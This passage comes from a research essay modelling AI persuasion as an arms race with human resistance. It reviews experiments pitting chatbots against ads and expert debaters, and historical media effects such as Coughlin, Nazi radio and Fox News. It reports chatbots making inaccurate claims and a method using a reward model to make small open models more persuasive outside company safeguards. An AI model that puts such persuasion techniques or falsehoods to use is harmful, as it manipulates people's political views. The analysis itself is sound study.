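With complete carry-over, the gap stays constant at *g* × *L* points. Someone who talks to the newest persuader in five years would be as easy to persuade as someone who does so today, even though the persuader would have improved by 10 points. Halving either the lag or the rate of improvement would halve the gap.

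With partial carry-over, the remaining effect grows with the persuader, by (1 − *c*) × *g* points a year. Faster learning can't prevent this, because when *c* is 0.5, half the effect would remain even if people learned instantly. Carry-over also matters more as persuaders get stronger. In the example, shortening the lag from three years to one would reduce the remaining effect from 10 points to 8, and so would raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.75. Once the persuader reached 24 points, the shorter lag would leave 13 points and the higher carry-over 10.5.

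If persuasiveness reaches a ceiling, people catch up within *L* years, but only as far as the carry-over, *c*, allows. The ceiling that Dan Williams expects would be reassuring if it were low or if carry-over were high. If the ceiling were high and carry-over were one half, people would be permanently easier to persuade than they are now.

The constant gap also depends on steady growth. If persuaders improved by 15 percent a year instead, people with complete carry-over and a three-year lag would always face about 34 percent of the full effect, a gap of 4.8 points when the full effect was 14 and 9.6 when it was 28. Neither kind of growth could continue forever, because attitude scales have an end. If people start at an average of 60 out of 100, no persuader can move them more than 40 points on average, and the steadily improving one in the example would reach that limit in 13 years. The dispute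 is therefore about how high the limit is and how soon persuaders will reach it.

### Arms races in biology

Dawkins and Krebs described evolutionary races of this kind in their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. Faster predators favour faster prey, which favour still faster predators. Under what they called the life-dinner principle, the side with more to lose may be under more pressure to adapt. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so natural selection should act more strongly on rabbits.

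By this reasoning, people should adapt well to fraud, since a victim can lose their savings while a caller who fails loses only a few minutes. The outlook is worse in politics, where a candidate who fails to persuade may lose office but a voter loses almost nothing by holding a false belief.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the principle with mathematical models and found that other factors easily override it. Selection depends on how often an animal meets its enemy as well as on what it loses when it does. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

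*b* < (*a* × *p*)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predator death rate ÷ prey death rate)

Here *b* measures how much failed hunts shorten a predator's life, *a* is how often each predator attacks, *p* is the share of attacks that succeed, and the death rates cover all other causes. Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half the attacks succeed and the death rates are equal. Then *b* must be below 0.25 if predators and prey are equally numerous, and below 0.0025 if there are 100 prey for every predator. Prey that seldom meet a predator gain little from getting better at escaping it, which biologists call the rare-enemy principle. They also gain little if something else is likely to kill them first.

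AI persuasion has a similar imbalance. Ace Parsi's campaign received transcripts of about 400 conversations, while a typical voter who replied had only one to learn from. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* discusses insects whose young kill the animals they feed on. It points out another advantage for attackers, because they may choose their targets while a target can't be sure which of its enemies will attack.

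On the other hand, the rare-enemy principle suggests that people would learn faster if AI persuaders became common, so the lag in the model might shrink as persuaders spread. People can also learn about a persuader from others' warnings, without meeting it, and developers can redesign a persuader without waiting for a lucky mutation. Biology therefore can't supply values for *g* or *L*, though it can help show what kinds of race are possible.

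Two of the results above have close parallels in models of evolution. In the second model by McLean and colleagues, predators and prey evolve their running speeds, and the gap between them often settles at a constant size while both sides keep getting faster. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which a population adapts to changing surroundings. If the surroundings change at a steady rate, the population follows with a constant lag, provided it survives. If they change once and then stop, it gradually catches up, as people do in the model when persuaders reach a ceiling.

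These biological models differ on what happens to a side that falls far behind, which matters for AI. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, selection gets stronger as the population falls behind, so the population eventually matches the pace of change. McLean and colleagues find that selection weakens once the gap is wide, because slightly faster prey still get caught. By their formula, raising the average speed of prey by a tenth of a standard deviation lowers the predators' success rate by almost 3 percentage points when the two sides are equally fast, but by only 0.3 points when predators are three standard deviations faster.

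People could be in either position. Someone who loses money to a chatbot may become much more careful. But someone who learns to spot one misleading claim in a conversation containing dozens may be no harder to persuade and may see no reason to keep learning. Carry-over would then fall as persuaders improved, and the gap would grow faster than the simple formula predicts.

### What makes resistance carry over

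Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, simulated a contest between 100 manipulators and 100 receivers. Each receiver decided how much effort to spend on a manipulator. Receivers did best with an effort of 0.5, but manipulators always gained from more. Manipulators could change their appearance, and receivers had a separate response to each appearance.

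With only one appearance available, receivers settled on an effort of 0.5. With two or more, the contest never became stable, and manipulators could extract more effort as the number of appearances grew. Selection did not act on receivers' responses to appearances that no manipulator was using, so those responses drifted at random. Eventually a manipulator took on an appearance that drew too much effort. Receivers then evolved resistance to it, but that resistance did not protect them against the next appearance, so carry-over in the race model was zero.

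The researchers then gave receivers a simple neural network, which tends to respond similarly to similar appearances. Manipulation continued, but at a somewhat lower level. When they stopped the manipulators from evolving, the receivers reached the best effort. Manipulation increased when they stopped the receivers from evolving instead.

A chatbot can vary its arguments from person to person, so people would need to learn something more general than how to respond to one style of argument. Enquist and colleagues expect a particular advertisement to work less well as consumers adapt to it. They also note that cultural inventions appear much faster than genetic ones, and suspect that this makes humans more open to manipulation than other species.

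Rules based on a single cue are especially fragile. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* models cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and hosts that throw out eggs that are too large. In the model, the cowbirds' eggs shrink until they are smaller than the hosts' own, and the hosts would then have to start rejecting small eggs instead. A reader who has learned to distrust polished prose might be fooled in the same way by a chatbot that makes spelling mistakes on purpose.

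### What researchers need to measure

*g* is hard to measure because it describes people without resistance, who will become harder to find as more people gain experience with AI. Replacing the human participants with a second AI would avoid this problem, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that such tests may overestimate human susceptibility in an OpenAI scenario where a model tries to obtain money.

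Most experiments also can't measure *L* or *c*. According to *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), most research on AI persuasion treats people as passive recipients of the AI's messages. To measure the lag, researchers would have to test comparable people repeatedly as their experience grew. Earlier media can show how long people took to adapt, but radio and television did not respond to their audiences' objections.

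Biologists already have an experimental design that would suit testing carry-over. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) describes "time shift" experiments, in which researchers revive hosts or parasites from stored seeds, eggs or frozen samples and expose hosts from one period to parasites from another. Researchers can't bring back the public of 2025, but they could test experienced and inexperienced people on both an old model and a new one. With the hypothetical numbers used earlier, the effects in points would be as follows.

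| Persuader | Inexperienced people | Experienced people, if resistance carries over | Experienced people, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from three years ago | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Newest model | 14 | 10 | 14 |

The column for inexperienced people gives *g*, which is 6 points over three years, or 2 points a year. An experiment that used only the old model would find that experience had halved the model's effect whether or not the resistance carried over, so researchers would have to test the newest model to tell the two cases apart.

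The model also leaves out how many people talk to a persuader. Suppose the remaining effect stays at 6 points while the share of people who do rises from 5 to 20 percent. The average shift across the population would rise from 0.3 points to 1.2, even though nobody had become easier to persuade. Optimists who emphasise scarce attention are mainly making a claim about this share, which those who worry about AI companions expect to grow.

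Finally, resistance can harm honest speakers. Similarly, birds that throw out strange eggs to defend against cuckoos sometimes throw out or damage their own, as *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* explains. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* finds no such harm in blackbirds, in line with most earlier studies of the species, and argues that hosts that lose nothing by keeping a defence may shut parasites out permanently.

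Researchers therefore need to measure *c* for truthful persuaders as well as misleading ones. It is unclear whether the training in *Train Yourself as an LLM* left people as open to truthful persuaders as before. The training made AI less persuasive in both ethical and unethical scenarios, but participants also viewed the ethical AI's recommendations more favourably.

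## How persuasive AI systems are and how fast they are improving

The race model depends on how far the best persuader now moves an inexperienced person, *P*, and how much that effect grows each year, *g*. Until recently, *P* looked unremarkable. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, then its strongest model, wrote arguments about as persuasive as human-written ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in all. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce.

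Hölbling and colleagues' search for studies ended in May 2025, and much of what they found is now old. Of their 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven had participants read one fixed message instead of holding a conversation. The format makes a large difference. In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved others about 9. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots. Results also differed between the seven studies far more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for this by model, format and subject together, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, and they warn that a regression with so few data points may be fitting noise.

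### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos. Its first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 online participants and tested support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points compared with an unrelated video, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Joshua Kalla's earlier work with David Broockman had found that campaign contact rarely changes votes in general elections.

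A second comparison, on opposition to a $15 minimum wage, also favoured the chatbots, by 13.6 points to 5.9. But a technical fault had replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers took the human figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The chatbots could also say more, writing a median of 614 words, several times what anyone can say in a one-minute video. Still, the same group had earlier found no significant difference between an older model and human persuaders in a similar setting, so the newer models are probably better.

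In November 2025, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against whatever view each of 6,157 participants held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions the most, by an average of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but the order was the same on both issues, and Claude had also led in August.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on elections, where optimists have their best evidence that persuasion fails. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They report that these conversations moved preferences further than video advertisements typically do. Bots arguing for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris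 each won over some of the other candidate's voters (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In all three countries, the bots that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason to doubt that the effects would recur in a real campaign. But the result is discouraging for resistance. According to the persuasion knowledge model, people who know that someone is trying to persuade them should be on their guard, yet these participants still shifted their views. They might have shifted further if they hadn't known, but only a comparison with an uninformed group could show this. Argyle reviewed this work alongside the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and judged AI to be effective at persuasion, "although not extraordinarily" so.

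### Against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against professional and competitive persuaders. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, and the researchers randomly matched them with an AI or human persuader without telling them which. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

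The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of an online panel, 87 others who had done best in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

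| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over uncoached debaters is 4.6 points across the pooled experiments, but 6.0 points when the comparison is limited to the AI in the same experiment. The 6.0-point lead is the right one to compare with the 4.1-point lead that remained after coaching.

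Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw its instructions, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, which were marked with how far each had moved the participant. Afterwards they wrote messages 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching may have helped a little, and it lasted only eight hours. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. A campaign facing a rival's AI persuader is unlikely to offset it by training volunteers alone, and may need its own AI.

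The debaters did draw level when the researchers slowed the AI down. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The throttled AI had to match them, which was harder than it sounds because models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day, using the formula

target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

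where *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the sample they had already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the sample, the new target would be (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

Throttled in this way, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). Participants stayed as long with the throttled AI as with the fast one, so the fast AI did not win by keeping them for more turns.

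### Claims, true and false

The throttled AI mainly made fewer checkable claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive humans were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, on a logarithmic scale. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

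The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, at 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion, and with how much participants felt they had learned. In one part of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Instructions to supply facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent in the newest version of GPT-4o then available, plausibly because a model that has to keep making factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

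Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations and found no detectable relationship between persuasion and the use of named sources and numbers. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship with persuasion, but a chatbot may make them because the participant already sounds convinced. The model also rated how prominent the sources were, which is different from counting claims. The throttling experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned conversations at random, although throttling changed the length, speed and content of messages together. Claim density is the most likely explanation of the AI's lead, but packing in claims may not be the best strategy for every model.

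How people could adapt depends on why the number of claims affects persuasion, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't determine. Each claim may add a little evidence. More claims may raise the chance that one suits the listener. Or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If people are judging the case by the length of the list, they could learn to stop and lose very little. If each claim adds evidence, they could resist only by learning less, unless they got better at telling which claims are true.

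### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training, and then adjust its behaviour in post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 17 models whose pre-training compute (the number of calculations used) differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasiveness. The gain was similar, at 1.83 points, for open models that the researchers had post-trained identically. For models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

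At that level, post-training seemed to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, though the two were about the same size. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers believed were considerably larger.

The researchers produced some of this gain themselves. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A group that wants a strong persuader may therefore not need a leading AI company's newest model, and could avoid the safeguards that come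 with it.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence also made it more persuasive. The average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that a persuader combining the best choices would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points.

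### A rough value for *g*

The compute slope allows a rough estimate of improvement per year, which these experiments did not measure. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released 23 months later. That is growth of 22 times, or 1.34 powers of ten, which is 0.70 powers of ten a year. Multiplying by the slope of 1.59 points per power of ten gives a *g* of about 1.1 points a year.

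| Models behind the slope | Points per tenfold compute | Implied *g* (points a year) | Range from the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Models that companies post-trained | 0.32 | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The estimate is weak. A campaign would most likely use a model from the bottom row, where even the sign of *g* is uncertain. The compute figures are outsiders' guesses about two models from different companies, and the growth between them may not continue. The slope also comes from comparing models of different sizes at about the same time, so it doesn't directly measure how persuaders improve over time.

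Above all, the calculation leaves out post-training, which could push *g* much higher. If the 3.5-point gain between the two versions of GPT-4o, less than eight months apart, were typical, persuaders would be improving by 5.5 points a year. That rate can't have lasted long, because three years of it would add 16.5 points, more than the whole effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured in 2026. The estimate is bound to exaggerate the trend because it uses the largest jump between two versions of one model.

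Comparing experiments from different years does not solve the problem, because their designs differ. The leading models had an effect of 10.6 points in the 2025 experiments, and AI had an effect of 13.9 in the first two experiments of the 2026 study. But the later conversations were longer, and they covered ten issues that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Grok 4 took part in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, three months apart. Its effect on the immigration question was 18.8 points in the first and 12.0 in the second, where it argued for both sides and always against the participant's own view. This change in design moved the figure by more than several years of *g* would at the rates in the table.

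Even a rough estimate of *g* is useful in the race model. Suppose *P* is 13.9 points, *g* is 1.1 points a year, the lag is three years and carry-over is one half. The remaining effect would be 8.6 points, with about 7.0 due to incomplete carry-over and about 1.7 due to the lag. Cutting the lag to one year would remove 1.1 points, while raising carry-over to three-quarters would remove about 2.7. If *g* is anywhere near 1, the answer depends mostly on whether resistance carries over, and much less on how quickly people learn.

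### Signs of a ceiling

Some results suggest that gains are getting harder to find. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models but an average of only 0.6 to models that companies had already post-trained. Companies' models may already be close to the best this method can do, although the researchers suspect that the models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The 2026 AI also stayed below the 15.9 points that researchers had estimated for the best combination of 2025 techniques, but it used a good prompt without special persuasion training, so it may not have been the strongest persuader available.

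If people are persuaded by the claims an AI makes, reading speed limits how much it can persuade them in one conversation. The fast AI wrote 294 words in each of about six and a half turns, or roughly 1,900 words. That takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The throttling results imply that roughly tripling the number of claims added 4.2 points. Another 4.2 points would therefore take another tripling, to more than 100 claims and some 24 minutes of reading, which few voters would sit through. A persuader might still improve by choosing better claims or by coming back on another day.

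These results are consistent with shrinking persuasive gains from larger models, but they don't show that persuasiveness has reached a ceiling. One good round of post-training could still add several points.

### Reach, money and time

Every effect in this section was measured in people whom researchers paid to take part. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many apparently found the conversation worthwhile. However, they had chosen to take a survey, and most voters have not. One firm sent 3 million campaign texts in 2026, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2 percent. The rate for Ace Parsi's campaign was 1.7 percent. If each of the firm's 35,000 conversations had moved people about 13 points, as the laboratory conversations did, the average shift across everyone it texted would have been 0.15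 points. The real figure is probably lower, since few people spend 14 minutes on a campaign text.

Texting may be a poor guide to how many people AI persuasion can reach. Hundreds of millions of people open general-purpose chatbots every week and sometimes ask about politics, and no campaign has to get them to reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also doubt that people will dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect so far.

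Their fourth experiment showed that AI could persuade people to give away small amounts of money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

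Among the 2,782 people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months.

The persuasive effect also seems to fade more slowly as time passes. About 40 percent of it remained after one month in the 2025 experiments, and about a third remained after more than a month in the election experiments, according to a summary. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet about a seventh was. This matters for people who talk to the same persuader regularly. The earlier example of monthly 10-point conversations levelled off at nearly 17 points because it assumed that only 40 percent of the total survived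 each month. If a seventh of each conversation's effect lasts for ten months instead, the total after eleven conversations would be at least 24 points, assuming that the effects add up and that people learn nothing from the first ten conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things that researchers should test next.

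## What radio, television and mobile internet did to opinion, and for how long

Conversational AI is too new to have been studied in a population for ten years. Radio, television and mobile internet have longer records, which economists have used to trace how each medium changed votes, in some cases decades after it arrived. None of the studies below was designed to measure the adaptation lag, *L*, but together they give a rough idea of how long it might be.

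### Hills, cables and channel numbers

People choose what they watch and listen to. Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than other Americans, but many did so before they found the channel. To isolate the channel's effect, researchers need cases where some places had access and others didn't, for reasons unrelated to politics.

Hills can help researchers separate radio's effect on opinion from other influences. Suppose two similar towns lie 30 miles from the same transmitter, but a ridge leaves one of them with mostly static. If the towns vote differently after a political broadcast, radio is a likely reason.

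The economist Benjamin Olken pioneered a way of making this comparison across many places at once. Software predicts the signal that each place received, and also the signal it would have received with no hills in the way. Researchers then estimate

vote share = *β* × actual signal + *γ* × signal without hills + other characteristics of the place

Here *β* is the effect of a stronger signal among places that would have had equal reception on flat ground. The other characteristics include the height and ruggedness of the place itself, because people in the mountains may vote differently for reasons unrelated to radio. If hills affect votes only through reception, the signal should not predict how a place voted before the broadcasts began, which researchers can check.

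Cable television and mobile internet reach different places in different years, so researchers can compare places that have the service with places that don't yet have it. They can also use differences in channel numbers, since a channel's position in the line-up affects how many people watch it.

All these methods compare places that had more of a medium with places that had less. If people with good reception pass on what they hear to people without it, the difference between the two groups shrinks and the study understates the effect. Once every town has the medium, the comparison measures only the effect of getting it earlier, so the effect may seem to fade only because the other towns caught up.

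### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. By the mid-1930s about 30 million Americans heard him each week, and he received more than 10,000 letters a day. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) studies his effect on support for President Franklin Roosevelt.

Coughlin first supported Roosevelt and then turned against him. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt's name in the transcripts. In 1933, 66 percent of the mentions were favourable and none were hostile, while in 1936 almost 80 percent were hostile and none were favourable. Of the 33 stations that carried Coughlin in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, when he still supported Roosevelt, so he can't have picked most of them to reach voters who were ready to abandon the president.

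Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger. The signal did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and the signal of network stations that did not carry Coughlin made little difference. Wang also compared neighbouring counties in the same state that would have had almost the same signal on flat ground but actually had quite different ones, and found a gap of 2.1 points. When the sample includes the South, where Coughlin had no stations, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and could be due to chance.

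Wang turned this into a persuasion rate. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points. Coughlin could only take votes from Roosevelt among people who would otherwise have voted for him, and Wang put that group at 70.7 percent of voters. The persuasion rate is therefore

*f* = 2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707) = 28 percent

The standard error is about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 46 percent.

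The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote without Coughlin looks too high. He won 58.4 percent in these counties, so the estimate implies that Coughlin lowered his share by 12 points. But only about 30 percent of people outside the South listened regularly. If Coughlin persuaded 28 percent of the listeners who would have backed Roosevelt, the loss was about 6 points. Correcting for this raises the persuasion rate only slightly, to about 31 percent, and does not change the conclusion. The listening data are a bigger worry. They come from a 1938 poll that asked people what they had listened to before the 1936 election, and they count only regular listeners. If Coughlin also persuaded occasional listeners, the true rate is lower.

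By 1936 Coughlin had been on the air for ten years. Many of his listeners had heard him call Roosevelt the country's salvation only three years earlier, so they had good reason to doubt him when he called Roosevelt a friend of communists. The persuasion knowledge model suggests that an audience this familiar with a speaker would be on its guard. Barnes's argument about trusted companions fits the result better, since years of listening may have built the trust that let Coughlin turn listeners against Roosevelt when he changed sides. The data can't show whether long-standing listeners moved more or less than newcomers.

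Coughlin lost his airtime in 1940, but his broadcasts continued to affect how people voted. In places where his signal had been one standard deviation stronger in 1936, Roosevelt's vote share was 3.0 percentage points lower in 1940 and 3.4 points lower in 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote fell sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, though some of it lasted another two decades.

The figures show only that people kept opinions they had already formed. They don't prove that listeners never adapted, because there were no broadcasts to resist after 1940. The effect of a single AI conversation faded far more quickly, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months. Coughlin's listeners had heard him every Sunday for years, and many had acted on his message by voting against Roosevelt, which may have helped make their opinions last.

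In 1939, people in states with a stronger signal for Coughlin's broadcasts were less likely to listen regularly to news broadcasts or to read a daily newspaper. States differ in many other ways that could explain this, but if his broadcasts were the cause, Coughlin may have kept part of his audience away from the sources most likely to contradict him.

### German radio under two governments

German radio shows how quickly a medium's effect can reverse. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without good reception. When the democratic government introduced pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government used the same transmitters for its own campaign. In the March election, about five weeks after he took office,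 radio raised the Nazi vote.

Wang lists persuasion rates for both periods. In September 1930, radio persuaded 36.8 percent of the relevant listeners to vote against extremist parties. In March 1933, it persuaded only about 9 percent to vote for the Nazis. Listeners may have become more sceptical when they noticed who now ran the radio, but the rates also differ for other reasons. The broadcasts in 1933 sought a different vote, and anyone who still opposed the Nazis by then had already resisted several national campaigns, so the people left to persuade were harder to move than average. The Nazi broadcasts had also had only weeks to work.

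Results also depended on the audience. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic propaganda worked best where antisemitism was historically strong and backfired where it had been weak. Some people therefore resisted it from the start because of what they already believed.

People who bought a radio in the 1920s could not have known that it would carry Nazi campaign speeches. Similarly, a chatbot could give balanced answers for years until its owner or a government changed its instructions. The change could take effect overnight, and users would still trust the chatbot because of its past answers.

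### Fox News

Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available on cable in 20 percent of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) examined votes in 9,256 towns and found that, after accounting for other differences between them, chance largely determined which ones had the channel. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it.

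*The Fox News Effect* estimates a persuasion rate of 3 to 28 percent of viewers, depending on how one measures the audience. The rate in *Blameocracy* similarly depended on who counted as exposed. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by the same two economists, uses 4 to 8 percent as its baseline.

They offered two explanations for the effect, which correspond to the two sides of the dispute about AI. The first is that viewers were rational but inexperienced, and mistook a slanted selection of stories for a fair sample. In that case, the effect should shrink as viewers discover the slant. The second is that viewers never allow for the slant, in which case the effect would be permanent.

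Four years of data were not enough to show how long Fox News's effect on voting lasts. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) followed the channel for longer. Where its position in a cable system's line-up led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote among them was 0.3 percentage points higher. The paper also models how people choose channels that suit their views and how those channels then change their views.

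Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and increasingly conservative coverage. Wang reports that the persuasion rate fell over the same years, with rates of 58 percent in 2000 and 27 to 28 percent from 2004 to 2008.

Each viewer became harder to persuade while the channel as a whole became more influential. The persuasion rate roughly halved within eight years of the channel's launch, even though its coverage was becoming more slanted. Of all the evidence from past media, this fall looks most like a population learning to resist.

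There are other possible explanations for the halving. The audience grew quickly, and people who started watching in 2004 may have been harder to persuade than those who sought out the channel in its first years. More partisan coverage may also have been less convincing to Democrats who came across it. The rates also come from a model and are sensitive to its assumptions. For the 2000 election, Martin and Yurukoglu's rate is five times the 11.6 percent that Wang lists for DellaVigna and Kaplan's study. The trend within one model is more trustworthy than either number, but such a large disagreement between two respectable methods makes it hard to put much weight on a halving.

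### Television in Russia and Italy

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In a 2011 study, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without the channel and found that it cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3.

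Wang gives the persuasion rate as 65.4 percent, the highest in the list of earlier studies. The rate is high partly because the party was small. Only people who intended to vote for a party can be talked out of it, so the rate is a share of the party's supporters. If everyone is exposed to a broadcaster that lowers a party's vote by two points, the broadcaster has persuaded 10 percent of supporters if the party started at 20 percent, but less than 3 percent if it started at 70 percent. The government's party won only about 23 percent in 1999, so each lost point raised the persuasion rate much more than it did for Roosevelt.

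We can't learn from NTV how long such an effect lasts, because the state-controlled company Gazprom took it over in 2001. A later study would have measured the effect of the new owner's content rather than what viewers had learned.

In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's private Italian network, Mediaset, reached some towns several years before others, with programmes that were almost all entertainment. He did not enter politics until 1994. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found that people in the towns that got the network early were more likely to vote for his party that year, and that the difference persisted for five elections. The effect was strongest among the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. People who had watched as children scored lower as adults on measures of cognitive skill and civic engagement, which the researchers think left them more open to Berlusconi's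 rhetoric.

By the 1990s the later towns had the channels too, so the comparison is between people with longer and shorter experience of the same broadcaster. The early towns were more responsive to Berlusconi, so longer experience of the broadcaster did not make people more resistant to its owner. But they had been watching game shows and soap operas, which gave them no practice at resisting political arguments.

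Something similar seems to have happened with Ronald Reagan, who hosted an entertainment programme in the 1950s. A study by Xiong, which Wang also lists, estimates that exposure to the programme persuaded 11.8 percent of viewers to vote for him in 1980. In both cases, viewers formed their impressions when there was nothing political to be suspicious of. Maynard worries about AI assistants for much the same reason.

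### Mobile internet

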